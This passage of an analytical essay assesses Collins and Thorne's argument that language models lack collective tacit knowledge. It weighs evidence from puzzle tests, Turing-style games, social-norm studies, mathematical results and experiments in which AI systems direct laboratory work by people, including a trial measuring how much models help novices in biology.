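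Collins wrote that the models' training had stopped in 2021. That was true of the first ChatGPT, but when the paper appeared OpenAI already offered a model trained on text up to 2023, and current assistants can search the web during a conversation. Each network still has a date at which its training text ends, and a search normally informs one answer without changing the network itself. Collins thought developers had thrown away the ability to keep up with society because they could not let models learn from it freely. He was wrong that they had thrown it away, but probably right that they could not let models learn freely. In 2016 Microsoft let its chatbot Tay learn from people on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist abuse.

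He also wrote that the models remembered nothing once a conversation had ended. Many assistants now save notes or search old conversations, and the software gives the relevant parts to the model as text. An assistant can therefore avoid suggesting a Father's Day present to a user who mentioned in an earlier conversation that their father had died. The network itself usually stays the same, so this is more like keeping a diary than growing up, but good notes are enough for many purposes.

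In 2024 Collins treated the understanding of speech as a future advance. That May, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, which could take in and produce sound directly, including tone of voice. Collins and Thorne wrote in 2026 that AI was "on or over the threshold" of handling fluent speech. Developers have also used speech as training material. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos. But public videos usually don't include private conversations, such as two physicists talking about a colleague over coffee.

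Collins and Thorne also say that nobody invites models into the forums where experts talk. This is no longer true of many workplaces, where companies have put assistants into message channels, shared documents and meetings. A model there may be able to read years of argument and find out whose proposals people tend to ignore. It may still miss a good deal, because people often save their frankest remarks for private conversation.

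Models can therefore keep up with social change better than Collins allowed and take in more of what people say to each other. His points about the order of a model's upbringing and who controls it still hold, because they do not depend on the assumptions that are now out of date.

### Libraries, markets and models

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people know. They think it is a mistake to regard the models as intelligent agents. One of their examples is a price. A baker who sees that flour has become more expensive may use less of it without knowing about the drought that caused the rise. The price leaves out nearly all the detail but is still a useful summary. They argue that a model summarises human writing in a similar way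 and can also rearrange it. Someone who gets a model's help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the people who rated the model's answers.

This agrees with Collins and Thorne's conclusion that the intelligence is in the humans. Farrell and colleagues also expect models to do worst in situations that are rare in the data or entirely new, which is close to what Collins and Thorne say about the frontier of science. But Collins asks how one might bring up a machine, and on Farrell and colleagues' view a model can't be brought up any more than a library catalogue can. They allow that some future AI might be an agent, but deny that enlarging current designs would produce one.

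Their comparison explains where a model's knowledge comes from better than it explains what the model can do with it. A language model can apologise or try a gentler approach when a customer objects, which a price cannot do. Developers now also run language models as agents that work on a task for hours, use other programs and ask people for things, which is hard to describe as consulting a catalogue. A human interpreter passes on what other people have said and still needs tact. A model could likewise pass on culture and also behave competently within it.

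### Learning manners from text

Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, proposes that language models capture "cultural intelligence" from their data. His argument can be extended. Besides describing good manners, writers show people taking offence, apologising and explaining what somebody should have said. A novel may follow the consequences of a tactless remark, and readers of an advice column may argue over whether a guest was rude. A model's training text therefore contains many examples of people being corrected, and people correct the model too when they later rank its answers. If Turner is right that people acquire conventions by forming habits and adjusting to feedback, this training could teach a model a good deal of social competence.

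Wallis thinks models may go wrong where they lack the experience of living as a human. He suggests that a model recommends glue on pizza because it has never tasted glue. Google's AI search summaries gave this advice in 2024, apparently because of an old joke on the forum Reddit. Most cooks haven't tasted glue either, but they would have recognised the joke, so the mistake seems to have more to do with social knowledge than with taste.

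His other example is harder to dismiss. A model may be able to state that Charles is a king and help customers use a company's website, but be unable to help King Charles use a health service website without causing offence. People have written a great deal about royal etiquette and about website support, but very little about how to combine them. A courtier who had never worked on a helpdesk would probably manage, because he could watch the king's face and adjust.

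There is also evidence that reading did not make earlier models socially competent. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey of published tests, reports that models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini could solve many standard puzzles about what other people believe, but often failed when researchers changed them slightly. In conversational tests, even the best models did significantly worse than people. Models also had trouble with real-world social norms and with adapting to cultural differences. GPT-3 had largely failed even the standard puzzles, so models were improving quickly, and these results are weak evidence about current ones.

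## How do language models do on tests of shared social judgement?

Members of a group often agree about what deserves their attention without being able to say exactly how they decide. Collins and Thorne give an example from gravitational-wave physics. Collins sent a small group of physicists a paper in which a physics professor argued that the standard detectors, which send laser light through tubes with the air pumped out, could not detect gravitational waves. One of the physicists said of the professor, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," but the group still chose not to study the paper further.

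Collins compiled eight reasons from the physicists' answers and his own knowledge of the field. The physicists had never heard of the author, the journal, or any similar article by him, and he had accomplished little in science. People who wrote for the journal mostly cited one another. Something about the style also seemed wrong, and the paper looked like a typical attack on relativity, which physicists regard as long outdated. Collins himself added the eighth reason, that physicists' training directs their attention towards some journals and assumptions and away from others.

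Collins and Thorne regard these judgements as collective tacit knowledge that models lack, but they did not give the paper to a model. Some later descriptions suggest that they did, such as You On AI Encyclopedia's *Collins and Thorne (2026)*, which refers to a "specific form of reasoning the LLMs could not reproduce".

A model with web search could check several of the eight reasons, such as the author's record and who cites the journal. Collins and Thorne accept that someone could make an index of self-citation, but say nobody would know where to set the limit. They also accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria from text alone. They object that physicists would not trust a statistical filter, because it would reject every radical idea along with the cranky ones. Physicists sometimes pay attention to a strange idea because they respect the person proposing it, as they did when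 Joe Weber claimed that his metal-bar detectors were far more sensitive than anyone had thought. By 1996, however, they had stopped reading him.

Researchers could fairly easily test a model on this. They could mix new fringe papers with ordinary ones and a few odd ones that physicists took seriously, then ask the model which deserve an afternoon of a physicist's time. Until somebody does, the fringe paper shows only how physicists judge.

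### A car or a goat

Collins and Thorne tested models on the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle in which a contestant chooses one of three boxes. One box contains a car and the other two contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to show a goat, then offers to swap the contestant's box for the remaining one. A contestant who wants the car should switch, because the first choice is right one time in three and the car is in the other closed box two times in three.

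In late April 2025 they gave 20 models a version in which the few survivors of an apocalypse play the game. All 20 advised switching. Seven answers mentioned the apocalypse, but only as background. Claude's answer was that "the math remains the same". No answer mentioned that survivors might prefer a goat to a car, because a goat gives milk and needs no petrol. Someone who wants a goat should keep the first box, which has a two-in-three chance of containing one.

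All ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne kept considered that the goat might now be worth more than the car. Six advised staying, although two of them wrongly thought the odds were even. Another wanted to switch to the open box, where the goat was visible.

Collins and Thorne excluded replies from four more people. One wrote only "yes", another said not to change but gave no reason, and two got stuck disputing the solution to the original puzzle. Even if all four count as failures, ten of 14 people took the goat's value into account and none of the 20 models did, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The models were not 20 independent cases, since six were OpenAI's and four were Google's, but they came from ten companies and all gave the same advice.

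A bigger problem is that Collins and Thorne explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people first, but gave the models only the new question. Someone who has just heard the answer, and then gets the puzzle again with an apocalypse in it, will naturally look for what the apocalypse changes. Without that introduction, a reader may reasonably assume that the car is still the prize. Giving the models the same introduction would have made the comparison fairer.

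It would also have helped to ask the models directly whether survivors of an apocalypse would rather own a car or a goat. Most models would probably have chosen the goat and given its milk as a reason. If so, they had the relevant social knowledge but did not apply it to a puzzle they recognised.

Collins and Thorne call this type of failure "overshadowing". People have written so much about a familiar problem that a model gives the familiar answer even when a detail has changed. In one of their examples, the writer Nikhil Anand asked GPT-4o about a dead cat that someone puts in a box with a nuclear isotope. The model gave the cat a 50% chance of being alive a day later, as if this were the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which the cat starts out alive. People make such mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer two,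 although they know that it was Noah.

Collins and Thorne acknowledge that one could describe the apocalypse result as overshadowing. That would make it weaker evidence about collective knowledge, because the error would come from too much writing about the old puzzle rather than from a lack of shared judgement about goats.

### What could count against the explanation

Collins and Thorne expect models to handle the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two, because people will have discussed it or developers will have put the answer in by hand. They think something similar happened with the Monty Hall problem. In 2023 Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still advised switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions got this right, which Collins and Thorne attribute to people having written about the glass doors in the meantime rather than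 to the models becoming cleverer.

This makes the claim hard to test, because it treats a failure as evidence that the model lacks human understanding and attributes a pass to somebody having discussed the puzzle. A pass by a model whose training text ended before the puzzle appeared would count against the claim. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 but says that its training text ends in September 2024. If GPT-5 suggested the goat's milk without searching the web, public discussion could not be the reason. Researchers could also write new puzzles, keep them private, and give the same set to older and newer models. If the newer models did better, repeating what people had said about those puzzles could not explain the improvement.

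Collins had already tried one such puzzle. He kept the doors opaque but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled this perfectly. Collins and Thorne say that how it did so "remains a puzzle". Presumably nobody had written about this version before. They could reply that discussion of the glass doors had taught the model to look for signs of where the car was. But a model that can use discussion of one puzzle to solve a different one has learned something fairly general, and that is much of what people mean by understanding a puzzle.

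In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tried a new variant on newer models. One door hides a car and each of the others hides a sheep, but one sheep belongs to a billionaire who will pay a great deal to get it back. The contestant wants that sheep and can recognise it, but the host can't tell the sheep apart. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens one of the other doors, chosen at random from those that hide a sheep, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

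The contestant should stay. Suppose the game is played 600 times, and the contestant's door hides the valuable sheep, the ordinary sheep and the car 200 times each. When it hides the valuable sheep, the host always shows the ordinary one. When it hides the ordinary sheep, he can't show it. When it hides the car, he shows the ordinary sheep about half the time. He therefore shows the ordinary sheep about 300 times, and the contestant has the valuable one in 200 of these, so staying wins two times in three.

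Several models still advised switching, although Avena and colleagues don't say how many. Their puzzle makes clear which animal is valuable, so it tests whether a model can give up a familiar answer rather than whether it notices what people would want. They tested models from eight companies, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without a setting that makes the model reason at length before answering. The models averaged 96% on 50 textbook probability exercises but 59% on 20 counterintuitive problems, on which the best model scored 84%. When the researchers disguised well-known paradoxes in new stories, scores fell by more than 20% on average. Some models recognised the originals anyway, so the true effect of familiarity may be larger. Collins and Thorne therefore seem right that models depend a good deal on familiar wording.

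The same experiment also counts against explaining all improvement by changes in human writing. On the counterintuitive problems, models generally did much better when they reasoned at length first. The models in each pair had presumably learned from much the same text, so the difference came from what the model did with the problem. Collins and Thorne accept that better design and training can improve models, and say they are describing only one class of apparent improvements. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but a rising score supports it only if somebody can show that the improvement belongs to that class.

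Avena and colleagues also added wrong suggestions to the problems. Accuracy fell by about a third on average when the suggestion was an incorrect argument that another model had produced. This might matter for the physicists' fringe paper, which was also a well-written argument for a conclusion that the experts rejected. Probability puzzles are very different from gravitational-wave physics, but a model that is easily swayed by plausible arguments would be a poor judge of what to ignore.

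### Passing as a member

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported a Turing Test in which each judge chatted with a person and a machine at once for five minutes, then chose which was human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, judges chose it 73% of the time. Without this persona, they chose it 36% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so some judges were evidently guessing or easy to fool.

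Longer games may be harder for a model. Sharon Temtsin and colleagues, also in 2025, set no time limit and found that all but one of their participants identified GPT-4-Turbo, though that was an older model.

The American results also do not show whether a model could pass among people whose language and customs appear less often in its training text. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested this in Finland. They preregistered a prediction that the model would fail. There is much less Finnish than English text to learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. In earlier Imitation Games, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

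In May 2026, 36 participants each questioned another participant and ChatGPT 5.2, in Finnish and about anything they liked. To keep their own skill out of the result, Segersven and Henttonen had the model write its own instructions for playing a human. It told itself to write casually, hesitate a little and sometimes forget details. They added only that each answer should be about as long as the human's. They scored the judges with a ratio that earlier Imitation Games had used:

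IR = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

A ratio of 1 means that every judge was right, and guessing would give 0. At the end of the games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the ratio was 1/36, or about 0.03. The model passed by the standard the researchers had set in advance.

Judges did worst when they relied on language. In 23 rounds they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and they were right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. One judge asked what advice the players would give to their ten-year-old selves, and chose the answer with a missing comma and a slang verb as the human's over one that recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. Judges did somewhat better when they looked for a personal history or for known weaknesses of language models. In games between people, language has been the most reliable way to spot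 an outsider, such as a foreigner, but the machine in the Finnish games had learned slang.

With only 36 games, the result is consistent with a true ratio from about −0.3 to 0.36, and at the upper end judges would be right about twice as often as they were wrong. The judges also had no special training. In 2008 Collins predicted only that machines outside social life would fail well-designed tests, and he could reasonably answer that such tests need judges who know what models can do. Still, ordinary Finns have used the same kind of game to catch people who grew up among them. The comparison is loose, because the judges and questions were different, but it suggests that the model imitated Finnish manners quite well.

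A model that can pass as a member of a nation may still fail to pass as a member of a smaller group. Segersven and Henttonen cite a 2025 test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This challenges the view that climbers' talk contains everything a model needs, though climbers may write about fear less than they talk about it with each other.

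### Knowing what is appropriate

A model can pass as human by being vague, so a more direct test of its social judgement is useful. In 2025 Pontus Strimling and colleagues asked models how appropriate people would find behaviour in 555 everyday scenarios. One such question might be how appropriate it is to laugh at a job interview. They compared each model's and each person's ratings with the average human rating. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than any of the human participants did. In a second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than 98.7% of participants and GPT-5 came closer than 97.8%.

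These results strongly support the view that models can learn manners from text. Nobody had to list the rules for them, and they did more than avoid gross blunders. But the comparison favours the models somewhat, because the people were giving their own opinions. Someone who dislikes eating on buses will score badly even if they know that most people don't mind it. A model trained on thousands of opinions is better placed to estimate the average answer.

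Strimling and colleagues also found that the models made systematic errors and that different models tended to make the same ones, so a second model would be a poor check on the first. A one-line scenario also leaves out most of what a person would use to judge whether behaviour is appropriate. Laughing at a job interview is usually fine if the interviewer has just made a joke, and less so if the interviewer has just mispronounced a word. Knowing what people on average consider appropriate is a large part of social competence, but a person also has to notice when a particular situation is an exception.

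### Conventions among models

Models can also form conventions of their own. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had models play a version of the naming game, which researchers had earlier run with people. The software pairs two models at random from a group, and each chooses a name from a list. They gain points if they choose the same name and lose points if they don't. The software shows each model the results of its own recent rounds, but nothing about the rest of the group. After enough rounds, nearly the whole group uses the same name, although no model has proposed it to the whole group.

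Ashery and colleagues also found that a group could come to favour certain names even when a model tested alone showed no preference between them. A few models that always used a different name could sometimes lead the rest to adopt it.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that these results look the same as "data leakage", meaning that the models may have read about the naming game in training and be reproducing its known outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the original researchers maintained that groups of models can do more than reproduce what they have read. They seem to have the better case on one point. A model may have read that such games end in agreement, but it had to learn from its partners which name its own group would agree on.

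The experiment supports Turner's idea that feedback alone can bring people to act alike. It is less informative about collective tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, because the models could see from a score at once when they had gone wrong, and agreeing on a name is much simpler than agreeing on what counts as rude. The models also formed their own convention rather than learning a human one, and a group of models that settles its own customs may even become harder for people to join.

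### Problems that nobody has solved

In their conclusion, Collins and Thorne make the broader claim that models fail as soon as they meet new kinds of questions that nobody has discussed in writing. Open problems in mathematics are a good test, because they may have attracted plenty of discussion but have no written solution. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, many of them still open.

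In an early announcement about the Erdős problems, in October 2025, an OpenAI executive said that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the problems, explained that the model had found existing papers containing the solutions, which he hadn't known about. This was useful, but it supported Collins and Thorne's view that models are best at the kind of work a librarian does.

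Later results are harder to explain this way. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved one of the problems more or less on their own. Nobody could find an earlier solution, though people found similar results with similar proofs. Avena and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical, include a May 2026 OpenAI preprint among AI's contributions to research. It concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, a question Erdős raised in 1946.

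Collins answered soon after OpenAI made a much larger claim, that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Many mathematicians criticised the claim, but Collins's argument in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* doesn't depend on the claim being false. He says computers can make real discoveries in a "closed space", where the rules are fixed or somebody has already cleaned the data. They may even find things that people can't, because people lack the speed and endurance. His examples of closed spaces are mathematical problems, chess, Go and predicting how proteins fold.

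Collins contrasts this with how Johannes Kepler established the laws of planetary motion. In the 1980s, people claimed that a program called BACON had rediscovered these laws. Collins says BACON found a pattern in figures that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to decide what counted as data and what was noise. In most sciences, people have to settle such questions by persuading each other.

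Closed spaces in science correspond to the hypernormal sciences, such as molecular biology, whose researchers agree on procedures. According to Collins and Thorne, progress there takes time and resources but neither creativity nor persuasion. Mathematics fits part of this description. Mathematicians nearly always come to agree on whether a proof is correct, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language. But their work does require creativity, because they can't find a proof just by following the rules for checking one.

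This argument may also be circular. Collins and Thorne say that if computers contribute new knowledge in some field, the field must be close to hypernormal. If that is how we recognise a hypernormal field, no discovery by a machine could ever count against their claim. Collins would need to identify these fields beforehand, perhaps by measuring how often their members disagree about methods. His reply is stronger if it concerns who chose the question. Erdős had already decided that counting unit distances was worthwhile, and generations of mathematicians agreed, so a model that solved the problem did not have to convince anyone that it mattered.

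AI research is a less closed field, because researchers must decide which experiment would answer a question and whether anyone should believe the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

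This is roughly what Collins would predict. The agents could write programs that ran, but they failed to satisfy people who knew the field. But two papers are a small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question in their own way may be hard to please. NeurIPS also rejects about three-quarters of the papers human researchers submit. A better test would give the same questions to people outside the original teams and ask experts to judge all the results without knowing which came from a machine.

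## Can an AI without hands work through people who have them?

A language model can't put grease on a thread, but it can ask a technician to do it. Managers get physical work done this way, and some direct specialists whose jobs they couldn't do themselves.

### The manager of LIGO

LIGO's project manager, Gary Sanders, later managed the Thirty Meter Telescope. In *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, Collins and Sanders (2007) ask how the director of a large new project can make technical decisions that researchers will respect, in sciences where he has never done research himself. They answer that managers rely partly on interactional expertise, gained by talking to the specialists, and partly on "referred expertise", which is experience from another field.

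In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) later divided referred expertise into two kinds. The first is technical. A manager may have learned something in high-energy physics that also applies to gravitational-wave detectors, although he needs to understand both fields to see how it applies. The second is experience of dealing with scientists. For example, managers learn that people who champion one approach tend to insist that rival ideas won't work and that their own is simple and ready to use, and good managers know when to discount these claims.

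Collins's argument with Barry Barish, LIGO's director, shows how technical such talk can get. Collins and Evans print part of it. Barish said that the 40-metre prototype had already got the noise about as low as LIGO needed, and that LIGO's greater length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with power recycling, which LIGO would use to get more light into the detector. It had not. Barish agreed that power recycling could add noise, but he expected it to be the boring kind that takes hard work to remove. Collins's question was about what the people who aligned the mirrors should do next, though he couldn't have aligned one himself.

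Asking a good question does not guarantee a sound decision. LIGO reached its design sensitivity in 2005, so Barish seems to have been right that his team could deal with the noise.

Sanders is also a weaker precedent for a language model than he first appears. In Caltech's *Gary Sanders retires from managing Thirty Meter Telescope*, Barish describes him as a physicist "trained at the highest level" who is also something of an engineer. He had worked on a giant particle accelerator before Barish recruited him to LIGO in 1994. His career shows that a manager can direct specialities he has never practised, but not that a person with no practical experience at all could. Collins, Evans and Weinel can imagine someone who has only talked to scientists contributing usefully to a technical committee, but think that in many circumstances this person should not have the scientists' power.

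### Judgement and execution

On Collins's account, talk can teach a manager which mirror suspension to try next, but not how to hang it.

Collins is less sure how to describe the manager's own ability. In an appendix to his 2020 paper, he notes that coaches and managers get better at their work by doing it, so managing looks like a practice too. He suggests separating contributions that depend on somatic tacit knowledge, such as muscle memory, from those that depend on other kinds, but does not resolve the problem. This may matter for machines, because a model can read about thousands of projects without ever having to live with the results of its own decisions, which is how managers learn to distinguish scientists who are right from those who are merely strident.

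The limits of what talk can teach matter more when a novice does the work than when a trained technician does. The technician already has the bodily skill and needs only a good decision from the AI, while a novice needs the AI's help to develop that skill through words or images.

### Work that needs no special skill

Much physical work requires neither a trained specialist nor a lesson. Collins, Evans and Weinel give the example of a driver who delivers heating fuel to a laboratory. The laboratory would have to close without the fuel, but the driver doesn't need to understand physics, and the physicists don't need to know how to drive a tanker. Someone who solves equations for the laboratory may also follow a set formula without knowing the experiment's purpose. An AI that could order and pay for such services could use them without even interactional expertise in the supplier's trade.

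Computers have directed simple work of this sort for decades. In many warehouses, software tells workers through a headset which shelf to go to and how many boxes to take. The workers already know how to grip a box, keep their balance and squeeze past a colleague in a narrow aisle without giving offence, so nobody had to program these skills into the software.

In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, while people from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, filled the shelves. They did this without trouble, but the shop lost money because Claude sold some goods for less than they had cost and let staff talk it into discounts. Newer models with better tools largely stopped the losses later that year. More capable workers would not have prevented the early failures, which came from Claude's poor judgement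 about customers. Judging customers well depends on collective tacit knowledge.

### Directing trained people and robots

Several projects in 2025 and 2026 let an AI choose experiments for others to carry out. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, described Robin, a set of language-model agents that looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, proposed drugs to test on retinal cells, analysed the results and proposed what to do next. Trained people did the bench work. Robin's proposals led to ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already in use, which had the desired effect on the cells. This doesn't show that it would help patients, and other researchers had already suggested drugs of this type for eye disease. But Robin did revise its plans in response to results, as a manager would.

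In December 2025 OpenAI reported a similar arrangement with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard method of copying DNA, scientists tried them, and GPT-5 used the results to propose more. The best version was 79 times as efficient as the original. This doesn't show how GPT-5 would compare with an expert who had the same number of attempts, and OpenAI has an interest in a good result.

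The largest of these projects used robots for most of the work. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes how OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Over six months and six rounds, GPT-5 helped design more than 36,000 experiments in making a fluorescent protein. The cost fell to $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 that another team had reported.

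It is hard to say how much of this GPT-5 achieved. People chose the problem, limited what GPT-5 could vary, and decided that it should aim for the lowest cost per gram. Reshma Shetty, one of Ginkgo's founders, told Buntz that people are still good at picking the questions. The biggest improvement came in the third round, when GPT-5 gained access to the internet and data-analysis tools, and the team improved two of the ingredients. Because these changes happened together, nobody can tell from the result how much of the gain came from better choices by GPT-5.

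Commercial software is beginning to divide the work in the same way. In R&D World's *Benchling bets lab automation can ground AI co-scientists in the physical world*, the software company Benchling describes a system that designs an experiment, writes instructions, waits while a scientist carries them out, and continues when the data come back. Its president, Ashu Singhal, says roughly a third of experiments are repetitive enough to automate, a third can go to outside contractors, and a third are one-off jobs that may never repay the cost of automation. He therefore doesn't expect people ever to leave the laboratory entirely. Benchling sells to people in laboratories, but his reasoning is plausible. An AI could order the first two types of work much as a laboratory orders fuel, but the one-off jobs would need a skilled person's time and attention.

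### What scientists use AI for

Most scientists still use AI at a desk. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, in which 54% saw AI delivering value in preparing documents for regulators, 21% in research analysis, and only 1% in the "wet lab", where people handle biological samples. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that also found AI less helpful in the laboratory, though researchers use it a great deal.

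Such figures may understate what AI contributes to physical work. If a model suggests an experiment and a technician carries it out, a manager answering a survey would probably count the benefit under analysis. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, looked at over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages, but scientists exploring new directions often asked the model what to investigate.

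After about a third of their requests, the scientists went back to the model's answer, for instance to have it check or revise something, and they did so more often when the request called for more expertise. The three researchers all work for OpenAI or are affiliated with it, and the scientists had chosen to sign up for ChatGPT. Still, the pattern suggests that trained people supply some of the judgement as well as the manual work. A technician who has done an experiment fifty times can see that a suggestion won't work and leave it out. Skilled staff therefore protect an AI that directs them from some of its own mistakes, at least as long as they feel able to object.

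The AI also has to interpret whatever they send back. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* tests this with 100 routine tasks in reading raw laboratory data. But a test that supplies the data can't show whether an agent would ask for the right data. The technician may also not report a detail that seems unimportant, as the length of the top lead once seemed to the laser builders.

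### Novices in a laboratory

A novice can't correct the AI's mistakes and doesn't know what to report. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models help novices. They recruited 153 participants with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the web alone or the web plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

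The participants came to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They knew what they had to achieve but received no instructions, and nobody was allowed to help them. They could try each task as often as they liked.

Only four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the web-only group (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 40% of the group with models and about 19% of the web-only group to finish. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference, but fairly good evidence that they did not turn most novices into competent virologists.

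The partial results favour the models a little. In growing cells, 69% of the people with models succeeded, against 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through the work, and at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of them completed the step. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes some harm, no effect and a substantial benefit.

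### Hands or advice?

One possible explanation for the poor results is that laboratory work depends on somatic tacit knowledge, which no text can convey. Some of the evidence supports this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and a video can show how a competent person moves. Some of what the videos conveyed was relational tacit knowledge, since it is easier to show than to describe, but the participants still had to practise the movements themselves.

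The results for individual tasks fit this explanation less well. Experts had expected novices to find growing cells hard, because a mentor at the bench normally teaches people how to keep the work sterile and recognise healthy cells. But more than half of the web group managed it. The models did worst on a task that involved assembling pieces of DNA. Much of the difficulty lay in choosing the right materials, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. This choice can be put in writing, so a good written answer would have solved the problem.

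*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the participants' conversations with the models. The analysis, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. It also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

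How the participants used the models may also have been a problem. Four in ten of those with access never uploaded an image, so the models had only a novice's description of what was in the dish. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, participants with access lowered their estimate of how much the models helped them, while those without access raised their estimate of how much models would have helped.

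Novices did much better on tasks that required no manual work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models beat novices without them on seven of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, and beat experts on three of the four sets for which experts' scores were available. A model can't work alone at a lab bench, but on these tasks the models often scored higher alone than with novices, so the novices must sometimes have made the results worse.

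The laboratory trial is weak evidence of how far a novice could get with current models. Nearly all the models used in it came out before August 2025, and later ones give better advice and read images better. But more accurate advice would not by itself give a novice practice, and it would take another trial to measure how many more people would finish. The trial was also easier than real life in some respects, because the researchers provided the laboratory, equipment and materials.

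### Guiding the hand

Words are sometimes enough to get a novice through a physical task. Emergency call handlers routinely tell people who have never learned resuscitation where to put their hands on a patient's chest and how fast to push, and those patients are more likely to survive than if nobody tries. Spoken instructions are enough here because the movement is simple and helps a great deal even when done roughly.

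Harder movements seem to need a teacher who can follow what the learner is doing. In 2021 Akhil Narang and colleagues tested software that analyses an ultrasound image of the heart as it appears and tells the user how to move or tilt the probe. After brief training, eight nurses who had never done ultrasound used it to scan 240 patients. Specialists judged nearly 99% of the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber. The study didn't include nurses who had the training but not the software, so it can't show how much the software added.

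Ali Fazlollahi and colleagues at McGill University ran a randomised trial of teaching by AI in 2022. Seventy medical students practised removing a brain tumour on a simulator that recorded measures such as how hard they pressed. Students who received feedback from an AI tutor scored higher in practice than those taught remotely by a human expert or given no feedback. These results may not carry over to real surgery, and a computer calculated the scores, which may have favoured students taught by one.

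Neither system was a language model, but both received information about the learner's movements without waiting for the learner to describe them, which the models in the laboratory trial mostly couldn't do. A novice with a shaky image of the heart doesn't know that the probe is a few degrees off, so can't ask about it. Giving a model a camera and a few sensors may therefore help a novice more than giving it more text.

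### Who has to know what

| | What the AI needs | What the people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a standard service | Enough collective knowledge to deal with a supplier | All the knowledge of the trade |
| Directing trained staff | Relational knowledge of the field, and a collective sense of which results its members will accept | Somatic skill, unsaid knowledge of their own equipment, and some checks on the AI's judgement |
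| Teaching a novice | Relational knowledge in much more detail, including what trained people no longer notice | Ordinary bodily abilities, and the practice that turns them into a new skill |

The AI does not need somatic knowledge in any of these cases, if that means being able to make the movements itself. But to teach a novice, it has to know a lot about how such movements go wrong.

An AI that works through people always needs some collective knowledge, because people have to be willing to do what it asks. Collins suspects that a machine without a human body may fail here. In a footnote to his 2020 paper, he suggests that there may be a further kind of body that can give rise to trust, and says there seems to be no way to make non-living things worthy of trust. The Glasgow physicists kept adjusting their sapphire for weeks because they had watched Checkhov work and believed him.

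People do follow machines that they have never watched at a bench. Drivers follow satellite navigation, for example, because its directions have usually worked. A technician could come to rely on an AI in the same way if its suggestions kept succeeding. This would be harder at the start of a long and discouraging experiment, when the AI had no successes yet and was recommending another three weeks of work.

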